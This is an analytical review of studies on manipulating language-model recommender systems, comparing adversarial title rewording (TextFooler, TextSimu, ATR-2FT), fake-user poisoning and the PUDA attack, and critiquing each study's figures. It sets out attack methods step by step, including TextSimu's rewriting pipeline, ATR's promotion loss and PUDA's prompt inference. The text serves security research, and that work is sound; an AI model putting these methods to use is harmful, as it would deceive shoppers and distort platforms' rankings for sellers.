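Fine-tuning reduced the gain from searching in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and dataset. The gain barely changed in the other, BertAttack on toys. For TextFooler, the gain shrank by 36% on sports goods, 39% on beauty products and 28% on toys. On the fine-tuned model, this attack took the average sports target from about 93 lists to about 382.

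Zhang and colleagues also conclude that attacks on the fine-tuned model need more queries and distort the title's meaning more, but the evidence is mixed. After fine-tuning, TextFooler averaged 94 queries per item on sports goods, up from 88, but BertAttack needed slightly fewer on toys. The attacks changed the meaning of beauty product titles more than they had before fine-tuning, but three of the four changed the meaning of sports titles less.

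The fine-tuned results better indicate what would happen in a real shop, because the zero-shot model recommended items poorly. Fine-tuning raised its NDCG@10 from 0.0078 to 0.0125 on sports goods and from 0.0126 to 0.0302 on beauty products.

The stopping rule also affects these averages, because the search ended as soon as an item's gain passed 0.05, the threshold for success. On sports goods, TextFooler's average gain on the zero-shot model was only 0.0127. If the search never left an item worse off, at most about a quarter of the targets can have reached the threshold. A minority of titles may account for most of the total gain, and the typical item may have gained much less than the average. The titles that reached the threshold might have gained more if the search had continued.

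### Would anyone notice?

Overall accuracy does not help detect the attack. When TextFooler edited a tenth of the catalogue's titles, zero-shot RecFormer's NDCG@10 on sports goods stayed at 0.0078.

Some of the title changes are subtle, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, but not all. Replacing "Nutrition" with "Nourishment" in the name of a hair conditioner raised its exposure rate from 0.0321 to 0.1438, and few shoppers would find the new title strange. But TextFooler also turned a "Smart Tablet" for children into a "Canny Table", which is a different product. That change raised the item's exposure rate from 0.0076 to 0.0768. On average, TextFooler changed 3.4 words per sports title, and the edited titles scored 0.575 for word overlap with the originals, where 1 means identical.

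A perplexity filter, which flags odd wording, would catch some attacks more easily than others. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-Neo, an open language model. The original sports titles averaged 2,159, which is already high because product titles are not normal sentences. DeepWordBug's typos raised the average to 5,595, and BertAttack's substitutions raised it to 7,760. TextFooler's titles averaged 2,071, slightly less than the originals, so the filter would have trouble telling them apart. On beauty products, however, TextFooler raised the average from 612 to 961.

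The study also has no human buyers, so it can't show how much of the extra exposure would turn into purchases. A title with a visible typo may appear on five times as many lists but put off some of the people who see it.

### P5, TALLRec and CoLLM

P5 and TALLRec reacted in the same direction. The figures below are average propensities.

| Model and data | No edit | Praise words | GPT rewrite | TextFooler |
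|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5, sports | 0.351 | 0.348 | 0.369 | 0.428 |
| P5, beauty | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| P5, toys | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.281 | 0.525 |
| TALLRec, sports | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| TALLRec, beauty | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.058 | 0.172 |
| TALLRec, toys | 0.555 | 0.525 | 0.560 | 0.710 |

TextFooler was the strongest attack in five of these six tests. On beauty products with P5, BertAttack did better, reaching 0.296. Blind edits again had little effect, with no change larger than 0.03 in either direction.

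Zhang and colleagues used one of P5's title-based templates, so the P5 result doesn't carry over to prompts that identify the item by number.

On TALLRec, TextFooler produced a far larger relative improvement for sports goods (174%) than for toys (28%), but the absolute gain for sports goods was less than half that for toys (0.069 against 0.155).

There is a serious problem with the TALLRec results, which is that the attacked model was hardly working. Its AUC was 0.585 on sports goods and 0.568 on both beauty products and toys, where guessing would give 0.5. CoLLM was no better, at between 0.563 and 0.586. The people who built these systems reported much higher figures on other data: 0.675 for TALLRec with only 64 film examples, and 0.81 for CoLLM on Amazon books. (The study's main results for TALLRec list the three AUC values under the heading NDCG@10, apparently a labelling mistake.)

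This weakens the evidence in two ways. First, if a model barely separates the items people like from the ones they don't, its probability of "Yes" barely reflects their preferences, and finding words that move it may be easier or harder than in a model that has learned those preferences. RecFormer's smaller gains after fine-tuning suggest that better training helps, but RecFormer is a different model. Second, the stealth test is much less informative, because accuracy that starts near chance has little room to fall. TALLRec's AUC on sports goods was 0.585 before the TextFooler attack and 0.584 after it.

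The CoLLM results are also faulty because the June 2024 preprint's table breaking them down by attack copies the P5 table digit for digit, including the number of queries and words changed. The numbers can't be CoLLM's, since the table lists its propensity on sports goods before any attack as 0.351, while the same preprint's comparison with fake-user attacks lists it as 0.578. The CoLLM figures in that comparison are usable, and they show that TextFooler raised propensity by between 0.08 and 0.19. The comparison has no such figures for the other three search attacks or the blind edits, so any CoLLM results for DeepWordBug or BertAttack quoted from the duplicated table are actually P5's.

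### What the queries would take

These black-box attacks require extensive access to recommendations, because each query used the results of 10% of users, or about 3,560 people on sports goods. TextFooler averaged 87.5 queries per item on zero-shot RecFormer, so optimizing one title was equivalent to viewing roughly 311,000 personal recommendation lists. DeepWordBug needed the fewest queries, at 38.6 per item, or about 137,000 lists.

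An outsider could see those lists only by controlling the accounts they belong to. The fake-user attacks on collaborative filters described earlier added accounts equal to 0.05% to about 5% of real users. Watching 10% of users would take at least twice as many accounts as the largest of those attacks. The accounts would also need believable purchase histories for their lists to resemble those of real customers.

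A smaller sample would take less computation but give noisier results. With 356 users instead of 3,560, the average sports target would start on only one list, and it would be hard to tell a slightly better title from luck.

Some platforms might give sellers part of this information, for example through a dashboard that reports how many customers saw each listing per day. A seller could then change the title every morning and check the count every evening, but 88 trials would take nearly three months, and the season, the competition and the model would all change in that time. The method would also require the platform to re-encode the title after every edit.

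For TALLRec, the attacker needs the model's probability of "Yes", which shoppers and sellers have no reason to see. The attack also takes a lot of compute, because each query runs a seven-billion-parameter model once per user. On toys, 10% of users is about 1,940 people and TextFooler averaged 46 queries, so attacking one title takes nearly 90,000 runs.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, call it unrealistic to assume access to either the model or its prompt. The *Stealthy Attack* results are best read as measuring how sensitive these models are to wording. They show that better-scoring titles exist close to the original ones, which matters to a platform, but a seller would still need a way to find them.

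### Popular items gain more

Many genuine ratings make an item harder to move in a collaborative filter, but in RecFormer a long sales record does not limit how much a new title changes the item's encoding.

Zhang and colleagues compared the 150 most popular items in each category with the 150 least popular. The popular items gained more exposure in all 12 combinations of attack and dataset. With TextFooler, exposure rose by 0.024 for popular items and 0.015 for unpopular ones among beauty products, by 0.016 and 0.013 among toys, and by 0.008 and 0.005 among sports goods. The researchers warn that title attacks could worsen the existing bias towards popular products.

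They also write that popular items need fewer queries. That is true for toys and sports goods but mostly false for beauty products, where TextFooler averaged 151 queries for popular items and 110 for obscure ones.

The figures are still encouraging for the seller of an obscure product. The product's exposure rate rose by 0.003 to 0.018, depending on the attack and the category, which is roughly one to four times an average item's starting rate.

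### Transfer between tasks and models

Searching on a surrogate model instead of the real system only works if the title's advantage transfers.

Zhang and colleagues first tested transfer within P5, which performs several tasks with the same weights. They took titles found by attacking its direct recommendation task and applied them to a second task, which is rating prediction according to the main text but sequential recommendation according to the results caption. All four attacks still raised propensity on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues call the transfer strong, but most of the gain was lost. TextFooler's titles raised propensity by 0.076, 0.168 and 0.264 on the original task for sports, beauty and toys, and by 0.022, 0.029 and 0.040 on the second.

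Transfer between different models was worse. The next table gives the average target's exposure rate for RecFormer, and its propensity for the other two models, when each model received titles that TextFooler had found on another model.

| Model receiving the titles | Model searched | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALLRec | CoLLM | 0.104 → 0.122 | 0.159 → 0.211 | 0.680 → 0.729 |
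| CoLLM | TALLRec | 0.587 → 0.625 | 0.216 → 0.273 | 0.360 → 0.397 |
| TALLRec | RecFormer | 0.104 → 0.086 | 0.159 → 0.149 | 0.680 → 0.659 |
| CoLLM | RecFormer | 0.587 → 0.580 | 0.216 → 0.206 | 0.360 → 0.333 |
| RecFormer | TALLRec | 0.00198 → 0.00086 | 0.00144 → 0.00040 | 0.00408 → 0.00255 |
| RecFormer | CoLLM | 0.00198 → 0.00103 | 0.00144 → 0.00064 | 0.00408 → 0.00187 |

Reworded titles that worked on TALLRec or CoLLM also worked on the other model. Titles found using CoLLM raised TALLRec's propensities by 0.02 to 0.05, less than the 0.07 to 0.16 gained by searching for titles on TALLRec directly. The comparison is rough because TALLRec's propensities before the attack differ between the two experiments (0.104 and 0.040 on sports goods).

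Edits tuned on RecFormer and applied to either of the other models, or the reverse, lowered exposure in all 12 cases. Titles that TextFooler had tuned on TALLRec cut the exposure rate in RecFormer by more than half on sports goods and by almost three quarters on beauty products. As with the praise words, changing a title without feedback from the target model tended to reduce the item's exposure.

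Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer only between recommenders built on the same pretrained language model, or backbone. TALLRec and CoLLM both use LLaMA, and RecFormer uses Longformer. P5 was not part of this test. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only one pair with the same backbone, and those two systems also have nearly the same prompt (CoLLM's adds two slots) and were tuned on the same Amazon data. Two LLaMA recommenders with different prompts and training might not share weaknesses to the same extent.

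Hou and colleagues make a much broader claim in their survey. They say that textual attacks require few resources, are possible under black-box conditions, and transfer across different language-model recommenders and tasks, so text tailored to one model may compromise several systems. The *Stealthy Attack* results support the claim for tasks within P5, though with the reduced gains noted above. For different models, they support it only when the attacker's copy closely resembles the target. A product on TALLRec did worse with a title tuned on RecFormer than with its original title.

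## Why do some studies find that small text changes do almost nothing?

In *Stealthy Attack*, TextFooler's word swaps multiplied the average item's exposure in RecFormer. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, also ran TextFooler on RecFormer, but found that it barely promoted the target item. After the attack, the target's hit ratio in the top 50 was 0.0012 on Amazon beauty products, compared with an exposure rate of 0.019 to 0.028 in *Stealthy Attack*. They conclude that minor text changes tend to have little effect on how text-only recommenders, which they call ID-free, encode an item. When they instead rewrote the target's whole text to resemble popular products, the hit ratio reached 0.0742.

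### TextSimu: imitating popular items

The rewriting method, TextSimu, relies on text-only recommenders giving similar encodings to similar texts. If many users' vectors point towards popular items, a text that resembles those items should score well with many users. The attacker needs a list of popular items, which platforms often display, and some way to see how often the system recommends the target. The method has five steps:

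1. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, encodes the target's text and the popular items' texts. The most similar popular item becomes the reference.
2. The program takes the 50 most similar popular items and builds a graph that links words appearing next to each other. TextRank, an algorithm that scores words by their connections, picks out keywords. A language model drops the generic ones, leaving 20.
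3. GPT-4o mini plays five sales experts with different personalities. Each rewrites the target's text to match the reference and include the keywords.
4. The model merges the five versions into one. The attacker publishes it and checks whether the system now recommends the item more often.
5. The experts take turns, in random order, to read the earlier versions and the feedback. Each can pass or propose a new version. The attacker then tests the text again, and stops when the result is good enough or the rounds run out.

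Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a three-pack of Suave lavender soap. The reference was a French soap whose listing described it as artisanal and "quad-milled". By the last round, the Suave soap was described as "meticulously handcrafted" and made with "a precise quad-milling process". Neither claim was in the original listing. The researchers write that the rewrite kept the core information, but it also copied a manufacturing claim from another company's product. Some of TextSimu's advantage may therefore come from describing a different product, which small word swaps are designed not to do.

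The next table gives the target's top-50 hit ratio in RecFormer after each attack. TextBugger alters characters and words, and Copycat replaces the target's text with that of a randomly chosen item. TextRecAttack is Wang and colleagues' name for the search method from *Stealthy Attack*. ATR-2FT is a rewriting method described below. The last row gives the exposure rate of an average item, which is 50 divided by the number of items in the catalogue.

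| Attack | Beauty | Instruments | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.0012 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 |
| TextBugger | 0.0014 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 |
| Copycat | 0.0064 | 0.0090 | 0.0015 |
| TextRecAttack | 0.0294 | 0.0096 | 0.0044 |
| ATR-2FT | 0.0588 | 0.0345 | 0.0076 |
| TextSimu | 0.0742 | 0.0544 | 0.0125 |
| Average item, no attack | 0.0054 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

TextSimu also had the best result on the other three text-only recommenders in the study. In RecFormer, it raised the target beauty product's exposure to about 14 times that of an average item. The office results need some caution because the published statistics for that dataset list more users than interactions.

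The attack also works without a commercial model. The hit ratio on beauty products rose to 0.0857 with Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, and was still 0.0643 with Gemma-2B.

### Feedback from the recommender

The TextRecAttack row is the best clue to why the studies disagree. Like TextFooler, this method changes individual words, but it tests each version on the recommender and keeps the ones that help the target. On beauty products it reached 0.0294, about 25 times TextFooler's result with the same model and data, and very close to the 0.028 that Zhang and colleagues measured with TextFooler on the zero-shot model. If RecFormer's encoding were insensitive to small edits, TextRecAttack should have failed too.

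The two studies probably tested different attacks under the name TextFooler. The original version was built to fool text classifiers, so it looks for word swaps that change the classifier's answer. Zhang and colleagues changed the goal to increasing the target item's exposure. Wang and colleagues say that their version replaces the most important words with synonyms, using the dictionary from the original code, and don't mention exposure as a goal. If they kept the original goal, their version wouldn't have selected words for how well they promote the item. Its failure would then match that of the randomly chosen praise words in *Stealthy Attack*.

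This comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of feedback, because TextRecAttack can also add and delete words, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many words each method changed. They also say the method requires fake interactions, but the original doesn't, so their version may differ in other ways. TextRecAttack's advantage over TextFooler was smaller on instruments (about five times) and office products (under four times).

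TextSimu receives feedback too, and its results don't show how much of the gain comes from that and how much from imitating popular items.

### ATR: training a model to raise an item's rank

A study of longer rewrites helps to separate the size of an edit from the feedback behind it. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, trained a language model to write descriptions that score well. Their main method, ATR-2FT, has two phases. In the first, a small model such as OPT-350M learns to write product descriptions by training on all those in the dataset. In the second, it continues this training while also minimizing a rank-promotion loss:

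$$L_{\text{promotion}} = \sum_{u}\sum_{i} \max\big(R_u - s(u,i) + \lambda_1,\; 0\big)$$

Here *u* runs over a sample of users and *i* over a sample of the target items. $R_u$ is the highest score the recommender gives any item for that user, and λ₁ is a small margin, set to 0.01. Suppose a user's top-scoring book has a score of 4.60 and the target has 4.20. The loss for this pair is 4.60 − 4.20 + 0.01 = 0.41, and it falls to zero once the target's score is 0.01 higher than the other book's. Raising the target's score further for that user doesn't reduce the loss, so training concentrates on users for whom the target isn't yet on top.

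The second phase minimizes the sum

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{promotion}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting words, which keeps the descriptions fluent, and λ sets the balance between the two goals.

An attacker needs the recommender's scores and their gradients to calculate the promotion loss. An outsider without these has to train a surrogate on recommendations or scores collected through fake accounts. Oh and colleagues suggest a limit of 5,000 accounts with up to 50 interactions each. Their Amazon books dataset has 28,000 users, so 5,000 accounts would equal 18% of that number, a far larger share than the fake-user attacks on collaborative filters used. The attacker would also have to know what type of recommender the site runs.

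A second method, ATR-ICL, needs no further training. It prompts Llama 2 with a few descriptions generated by ATR-2FT and an instruction to rewrite the target's description in the same style.

Oh and colleagues tested four recommenders that combine item text with learned user and item embeddings. HybridMF and AMR are forms of collaborative filtering with added text, while UniSRec and FDSA predict the next item in a user's history. The targets were a random 1% of the books, about 100, and the attack rewrote the text for all of them at once. In the table, the first number is the targets' average rank (a lower number is better for the attacker), and the second is the share of places in users' top-20 lists that the targets filled.

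| Description | HybridMF | AMR | UniSRec | FDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 543 / 10.9% | 549 / 9.1% | 552 / 8.8% | 550 / 9.7% |
| Word swaps (A2T) | 512 / 19.8% | 552 / 8.5% | 551 / 9.2% | 548 / 10.2% |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 579 / 12.3% | 543 / 8.5% | 523 / 9.0% | 550 / 10.4% |
| ATR-2FT, full access | 366 / 55.9% | 497 / 9.0% | 395 / 18.0% | 515 / 13.0% |
| ATR-2FT, surrogate | 385 / 55.2% | 529 / 8.2% | 457 / 14.7% | 540 / 10.4% |
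| ATR-ICL | 536 / 35.7% | 526 / 8.0% | 433 / 16.2% | 535 / 10.2% |

On HybridMF, the targets went from filling about 2 of the 20 places on a user's list to about 11, but on AMR they gained none. Oh and colleagues attribute AMR's resistance to its training, which included altered text features. They attribute FDSA's resistance to its reliance on item IDs.

These shares are not comparable with the exposure rates in other studies, because the researchers seem to have ranked the targets against only a sample of the 10,000-book catalogue. The targets started with an average rank near 550 and about 9% of places, as they would in a random ordering of roughly 1,100 books that included 100 targets.

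The results show that a large edit isn't enough to improve a product's rank. When GPT-4 rewrote entire descriptions without feedback, the targets' average rank on HybridMF got worse by 37 places. Fine-tuning OPT on product descriptions without the promotion loss also left the average rank slightly worse, at 551, although the targets' share of top-20 places doubled to 23%. Training with the promotion loss but without the first phase improved the average rank to 398, most of the way to the full method's 366.

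Small edits made without feedback from the recommender also worked better on some recommenders than on others. A2T, like the other two word-swapping methods in the study, searched for replacements that changed the output of a classifier trained to tell above-average ratings from below-average ones. It did almost nothing on three recommenders, but on HybridMF it nearly doubled the targets' share of top-20 places, and on Amazon electronics it more than tripled that share, from 7.5% to 24.1%. HybridMF predicts ratings, so words that people use for well-rated products may have helped there.

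Attacks with full access don't always beat those that use a surrogate. When Oh and colleagues replaced OPT with another text generator, POINTER, the surrogate version did better on HybridMF, with an average rank of 381 against 465 for the full-access version. An attacker with more information shouldn't do worse, so some of the differences in the table may reflect how well a particular training run went.

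Five people each received 20 sets of unlabelled descriptions and picked the most realistic. Each set contained the original, a rewrite by GPT-2 (an older OpenAI model) and a rewrite by ATR-2FT. They chose ATR-2FT's version 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times. If they made one choice per set, they chose the original the other 59 times. The test did not measure accuracy, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that ATR-ICL often produced descriptions unrelated to the product and that some rewrites contained invented details. They argue that this matters less to an attacker, whose aim is to promote the product.

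### Edits limited to a tenth of the text

A third study limited the size of the edits directly. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2025) attacked a retrieval-augmented recommender. The system used text encodings to retrieve 50 candidate films, and a language model then turned them into a final list of 20.

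The researchers tried to promote unpopular films and demote popular ones. They told a language model to add emotional words to each description, borrow phrases from five films in the opposite popularity group, or do both, changing at most 10% of the tokens. None of these methods used feedback on the film's rank. The table shows the edited films' average rank at the retrieval stage with two text encoders. A lower number means a film ranked closer to the top.

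| Edit | Promotion, OpenAI | Promotion, Sentence Transformer | Demotion, OpenAI | Demotion, Sentence Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.53 | 21.01 | 25.56 | 26.99 |
| Emotional words | 28.65 | 33.00 | 22.80 | 21.69 |
| Borrowed phrases | 28.54 | 29.23 | 24.66 | 25.13 |
| Both | 25.16 | 32.16 | 20.60 | 25.91 |

Promotion worked with the OpenAI encoder and backfired with Sentence Transformer. Demotion moved the films up instead of down in all six cases. Results for the final lists were similar. Over both stages, promotion succeeded in eight of nine comparisons with OpenAI and one of nine with Sentence Transformer. Demotion succeeded in one of nine with each encoder.

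Nazary and colleagues nevertheless conclude that small rewrites are effective in both directions, and that combining the two kinds of edit pushes popular films down the most. Their results contradict the claim about demotion. The positive results for promotion are also weak evidence, because several averages for the final lists, such as 1.00, 4.67 and 8.25, seem to be based on only a few appearances.

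The language model also sometimes exceeded the 10% limit. In the paper's example, the emotional edit lengthened an 11-word description to 25 words, and the version with borrowed phrases named a different film. The study is therefore a poor test of whether small edits work, but it shows that the same wording can help an item with one encoder and hurt it with another.

### Popularity, timing and length of text

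The studies differ in several ways besides feedback:

| Study | Target items | Text edited | Did the model train on the edited text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Random 10% | Title | No |
| Wang and colleagues | From the least popular 90% | Full item text | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | Random 1% | First 100 words of description | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Five of the least popular | Title | Yes |

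The two conflicting studies, in the first two rows of the table, differ in every column. No study changed one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, but some results still limit what each condition can explain.

Popularity can't fully explain TextFooler's failure, since TextRecAttack succeeded on targets from the same group. That group is also less unusual than it sounds, because it includes nine in ten items. When Zhang and colleagues attacked only their 150 least popular beauty products, TextFooler still raised the exposure rate by 0.015. But every item in their data had at least five interactions, while Wang and colleagues' beauty products averaged 2.2.

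The target's starting rank may matter more than its popularity. An item ranked 60th for many users needs a much smaller improvement to enter their top 50 than one ranked 6,000th. In their preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues chose targets that had almost no chance of being recommended. Comparing gains by starting rank would test this explanation, but neither study does this.

**Timing** could matter because a model that trains on the new text also trains on data showing how few people have chosen the item. It might learn to associate the new wording with an unpopular product, which would cancel some of the gain. But TextRecAttack and TextSimu also changed the text before training, and both raised the hit ratio well above TextFooler's, so retraining doesn't always remove the benefit. Researchers would have to test the same edits made before and after training to find out how much it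 removes.

Text length plausibly explains part of this. Three new words make up a large part of a ten-word title but a small part of a full description, so they should shift the description's encoding less. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that the edits were too minor to register. The studies can't settle this, because none of them compares the same edits in a title and in a full description.

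The nearest thing to a replication is a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, which used the public code from *Stealthy Attack*. It found that, without fake users, none of the four attacks put the targets on more than 0.13% of users' top-50 lists. The study combined very unpopular targets with retraining and a different recommender, so it can't show which of the three weakened the attacks. Other researchers still treat these attacks as effective. *GuardAgent* (2026), a study of defences, includes TextFooler and BertAttack in its standard tests, but it follows earlier attack studies in choosing which systems to attack.

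### Average rank and the top of the list

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. TextFooler's hit ratio was only 0.0012 on both beauty and office products. That is less than a quarter of an average item's exposure on beauty products, but about five times the average on office products, where the catalogue is much larger. If a target started at 0.0002, reaching 0.0012 would be a 500% increase, more than most of the relative gains in *Stealthy Attack*. Wang and colleagues' main results don't include the hit ratios before the attack, so we can't tell from them whether TextFooler failed in relative terms. Either way, the absolute gap between the two studies on beauty products remains.

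Reporting average rank can also make an attack look stronger than it would to users. In *PACT*, Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026) repeated ATR-2FT with Gemma 4, a much newer model, on three news recommenders, NAML, NRMS and LSTUR. They rewrote 300 headlines and ranked them among 42,416 articles, without retraining the recommenders on the new text. They also tested a plain rewrite, for which Gemma 4 received only instructions and no feedback.

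| Result without a defence | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average places gained, ATR-2FT | 1,215 | 1,789 | 672 |
| Targets in a user's top 50, ATR-2FT | 0.120 | 0.337 | 0.164 |
| Targets in a user's top 50, plain rewrite | 0.124 | 0.395 | 0.202 |

ATR-2FT moved the average headline up by hundreds of places but put fewer targets in the top 50 than the plain rewrite, which had worsened the average rank on NAML and LSTUR. A headline that climbs from 20,000th place to 18,000th improves the average, but readers still won't see it. ATR-2FT also improved a headline's rank for only 52% to 56% of user-headline pairs. Chen and colleagues don't list top-50 counts for the original headlines, so the effect of either attack on exposure is unknown.

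The result contrasts with an additional experiment by Zhang and colleagues on the same news dataset, in which TextFooler raised the average exposure rate in a fine-tuned RecFormer from 0.7% to 4.6%. The two experiments used different recommenders and also differed in their use of feedback. TextFooler used about 100 queries per headline to test changes. Chen and colleagues trained ATR-2FT on 3,000 other headlines, then used it to write one version of each target headline without testing the result. In the original ATR study, the model was trained on the target items themselves.

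## Are language-model recommenders harder to poison with fake users?

Language-model recommenders still learn from purchase records, so a seller could register fake accounts instead of changing an item's title. Zhang and colleagues tested fake-user attacks in *Stealthy Attack* and concluded that they are ineffective against these recommenders because the recommenders rely mainly on item text. The attacks had very small effects on RecFormer, but the experiments don't establish that text is the reason, or that the same attacks would have affected an ID-based system more.

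### Fake users in RecFormer

The researchers used the four standard methods: Random, Bandwagon, AUSH and Leg-UP. For each one, they trained RecFormer on the real and fake purchases together and measured the target items' average exposure rate. Without fake users, the rate was 0.00289 on sports goods, 0.00422 on toys and 0.00449 on beauty products. The attacks raised it to at most 0.00299 on sports goods and 0.00434 on toys, and all four lowered it on beauty products.

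Changes this small could be due to chance. Elsewhere in the study, fine-tuned RecFormer gave the sports targets an exposure rate of 0.00261 with no attack. That differs from the unattacked rate in this test by more than twice the largest gain from fake users here.

A further test on toys varied the number of accounts, using only Bandwagon, in which the fake users also buy popular items.

| Fake accounts | Share of real users | Exposure rate | Lists per target | NDCG@10 |
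|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00422 | 82 | 0.0367 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.00434 | 84 | 0.0351 |
| 200 | 1.0% | 0.00448 | 87 | 0.0351 |
| 500 | 2.6% | 0.00463 | 90 | 0.0347 |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 0.00481 | 93 | 0.0340 |

The main test evidently used 100 accounts, since its Bandwagon result for toys matches that row exactly.

Exposure rose at every step, so the fake accounts probably had some effect. But 1,000 of them put the average target on only about 11 more lists, while NDCG@10 fell by 7%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a platform could notice the lost accuracy. Rewording titles with TextFooler put the average toy on about 335 lists. (In the test with different numbers of accounts, they list TextFooler's exposure rate as 0.01886, which is its result for beauty products. The figure for toys is 0.01725.)

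The comparison favored TextFooler, which tested its changes on RecFormer and kept the ones that helped, while the fake-user methods received no feedback from RecFormer. A fairer comparison would include fake users tuned on RecFormer itself.

Zhang and colleagues also don't explain how they divided the roughly 1,190 target toys among the 100 fake accounts, so it is unclear how many fake purchases each target received. If each account promoted one toy, more than 1,000 targets got no fake purchases, and the weak result is unsurprising. If every account bought all the targets, each target got 100 fake purchases, and the weak result would be good evidence of resistance. Those accounts would also have been easy to spot, because real customers in this dataset averaged about seven purchases.

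### Why reading text might dilute a fake purchase

There are reasons to expect some resistance from a text-only recommender. In matrix factorization, a fake purchase directly moves the vector of the item bought. RecFormer has no separate vector for each item. Training on the fake purchase changes the language model's shared weights, and every item's encoding changes with them. Let $\Delta W$ be the change in the weights, and let $J_j$ describe how item *j*'s encoding responds to such changes. For a user with vector $h_u$, the target *i* gains on a rival *j* by roughly

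$$h_u \cdot (J_i - J_j)\,\Delta W$$

Fake purchases affect two items with almost the same text in almost the same way. A fake purchase of one eyebrow pencil should therefore also raise the scores of other eyebrow pencils, and improve that pencil's rank among them less than if only its own score rose. Measuring the exposure of similar products before and after an attack would test this, but Zhang and colleagues report exposure only for the targeted products.

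TALLRec may have a different kind of protection, because it can learn from as few as 64 examples. If a platform tuned it on 64 histories drawn at random from 19,412 real users and 100 fake ones, the chance of drawing at least one fake history would be about 28%.

CoLLM should be easier to poison than TALLRec because it takes its ID embeddings from an ordinary collaborative filter, where fake purchases can directly move the target item's embedding.

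### TALLRec and CoLLM

The results for these two systems were too erratic to test that prediction. The table gives the targets' average propensity. Zhang and colleagues report no fake-user results for P5, which they attacked using weights that others had tuned.

| Attack | TALLRec, sports | TALLRec, beauty | TALLRec, toys | CoLLM, sports | CoLLM, beauty | CoLLM, toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
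| None | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.555 | 0.578 | 0.225 | 0.384 |
| Random | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.365 | 0.572 | 0.275 | 0.249 |
| Bandwagon | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.549 | 0.568 | 0.237 | 0.349 |
| AUSH | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.247 | 0.496 |
| Leg-UP | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.192 | 0.398 |
| TextFooler | 0.109 | 0.172 | 0.710 | 0.656 | 0.387 | 0.576 |

Fake users raised propensity in 11 of 24 cases, about as often as expected by chance. Some changes were large. AUSH raised CoLLM's propensity for toys by 0.11, more than TextFooler did for sports goods, but it cut TALLRec's propensity for beauty products by 95%.

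Fake purchases of an item shouldn't cut a model's propensity to recommend it by 95%, so a more likely explanation is that retraining changed how readily the model answers "Yes" about any product. Even without an attack, TALLRec's propensity to recommend sports goods differed between two parts of the study by more than fake users ever changed it. The study doesn't include propensities for items that nobody was promoting, which would have revealed such a shift. TextFooler's results avoid this problem because the attack doesn't change the model.

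The AUC results are more consistent. AUC fell in all 24 cases, by up to 0.05, although both models were already close to random guessing. This supports the researchers' point that fake users can reduce accuracy, at least in these poorly performing models.

### Fake users and rewritten text together

Wang and colleagues, who developed the rewriting attack TextSimu, got a different result when they tested fake users in a preliminary experiment on Amazon beauty products. They used two fake-user attacks, Random and Bandwagon, against two text-only recommenders, MoRec and UniSRec. The target items' hit ratio in the top 50 rose as the number of fake users grew. Small text edits on the same systems never raised it above 0.1%.

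They nevertheless dismissed fake users as too expensive, arguing that even 0.1% of the user base is an impractical budget. In their dataset of 13,952 users, that is 14 accounts. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, chose 0.1% and 0.05% as budgets for a practical attack. Whether such a budget is practical depends partly on the size of the site, since 0.1% of 100 million users is 100,000 accounts. Hou and colleagues repeat the cost argument in their survey, calling fake-user attacks effective but infeasible at the scale required.

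Wang and colleagues then added fake users to TextSimu's rewritten descriptions. The table shows the target's top-50 hit ratio.

| Recommender and data | TextSimu alone | With Random users | With Bandwagon users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRec, beauty | 0.0281 | 0.0337 | 0.0313 |
| ZESRec, beauty | 0.0315 | 0.0441 | 0.0411 |
| UniSRec, beauty | 0.0511 | 0.0791 | 0.0722 |
| RecFormer, beauty | 0.0742 | 0.0989 | 0.0995 |
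| MoRec, instruments | 0.0161 | 0.0245 | 0.0223 |
| ZESRec, instruments | 0.0283 | 0.0333 | 0.0321 |
| UniSRec, instruments | 0.0512 | 0.0672 | 0.0622 |
| RecFormer, instruments | 0.0544 | 0.0782 | 0.0671 |

Fake users raised the hit ratio in all 16 cases, by 11% to 55%. With RecFormer on beauty products, fake users generated by the Random method raised it by 0.025, which equals about 345 more recommendation lists. In *Stealthy Attack*, however, the same method lowered exposure for the same model and product category.

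Sparse data may explain part of the difference. Items in the TextSimu beauty dataset averaged 2.2 interactions, so even a few fake purchases could outnumber the real ones. In *Stealthy Attack*, beauty products averaged about 14. The number of fake users may also matter, but Wang and colleagues don't state it for the combined attack. They also don't report results for fake users without the rewritten text, so readers can't tell whether the combined effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

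### PUDA: an attack without the prompt

Zhao and colleagues designed a combined attack for an outsider who knows neither the recommender's weights nor its prompt. They presented it in July 2026 at SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval. The attack, PUDA, assumes that the attacker can see some customers' purchase histories, make a limited number of queries, register fake accounts and edit the target's title. It has four stages:

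1. **Infer the prompt.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives observed purchase histories along with the item each customer chose next, and proposes instructions that might produce those answers. The program scores each instruction by how well a surrogate model predicts customers' next items when using it. GPT-4o then combines the two best instructions and alters other good ones. This repeats until the top score stops rising.
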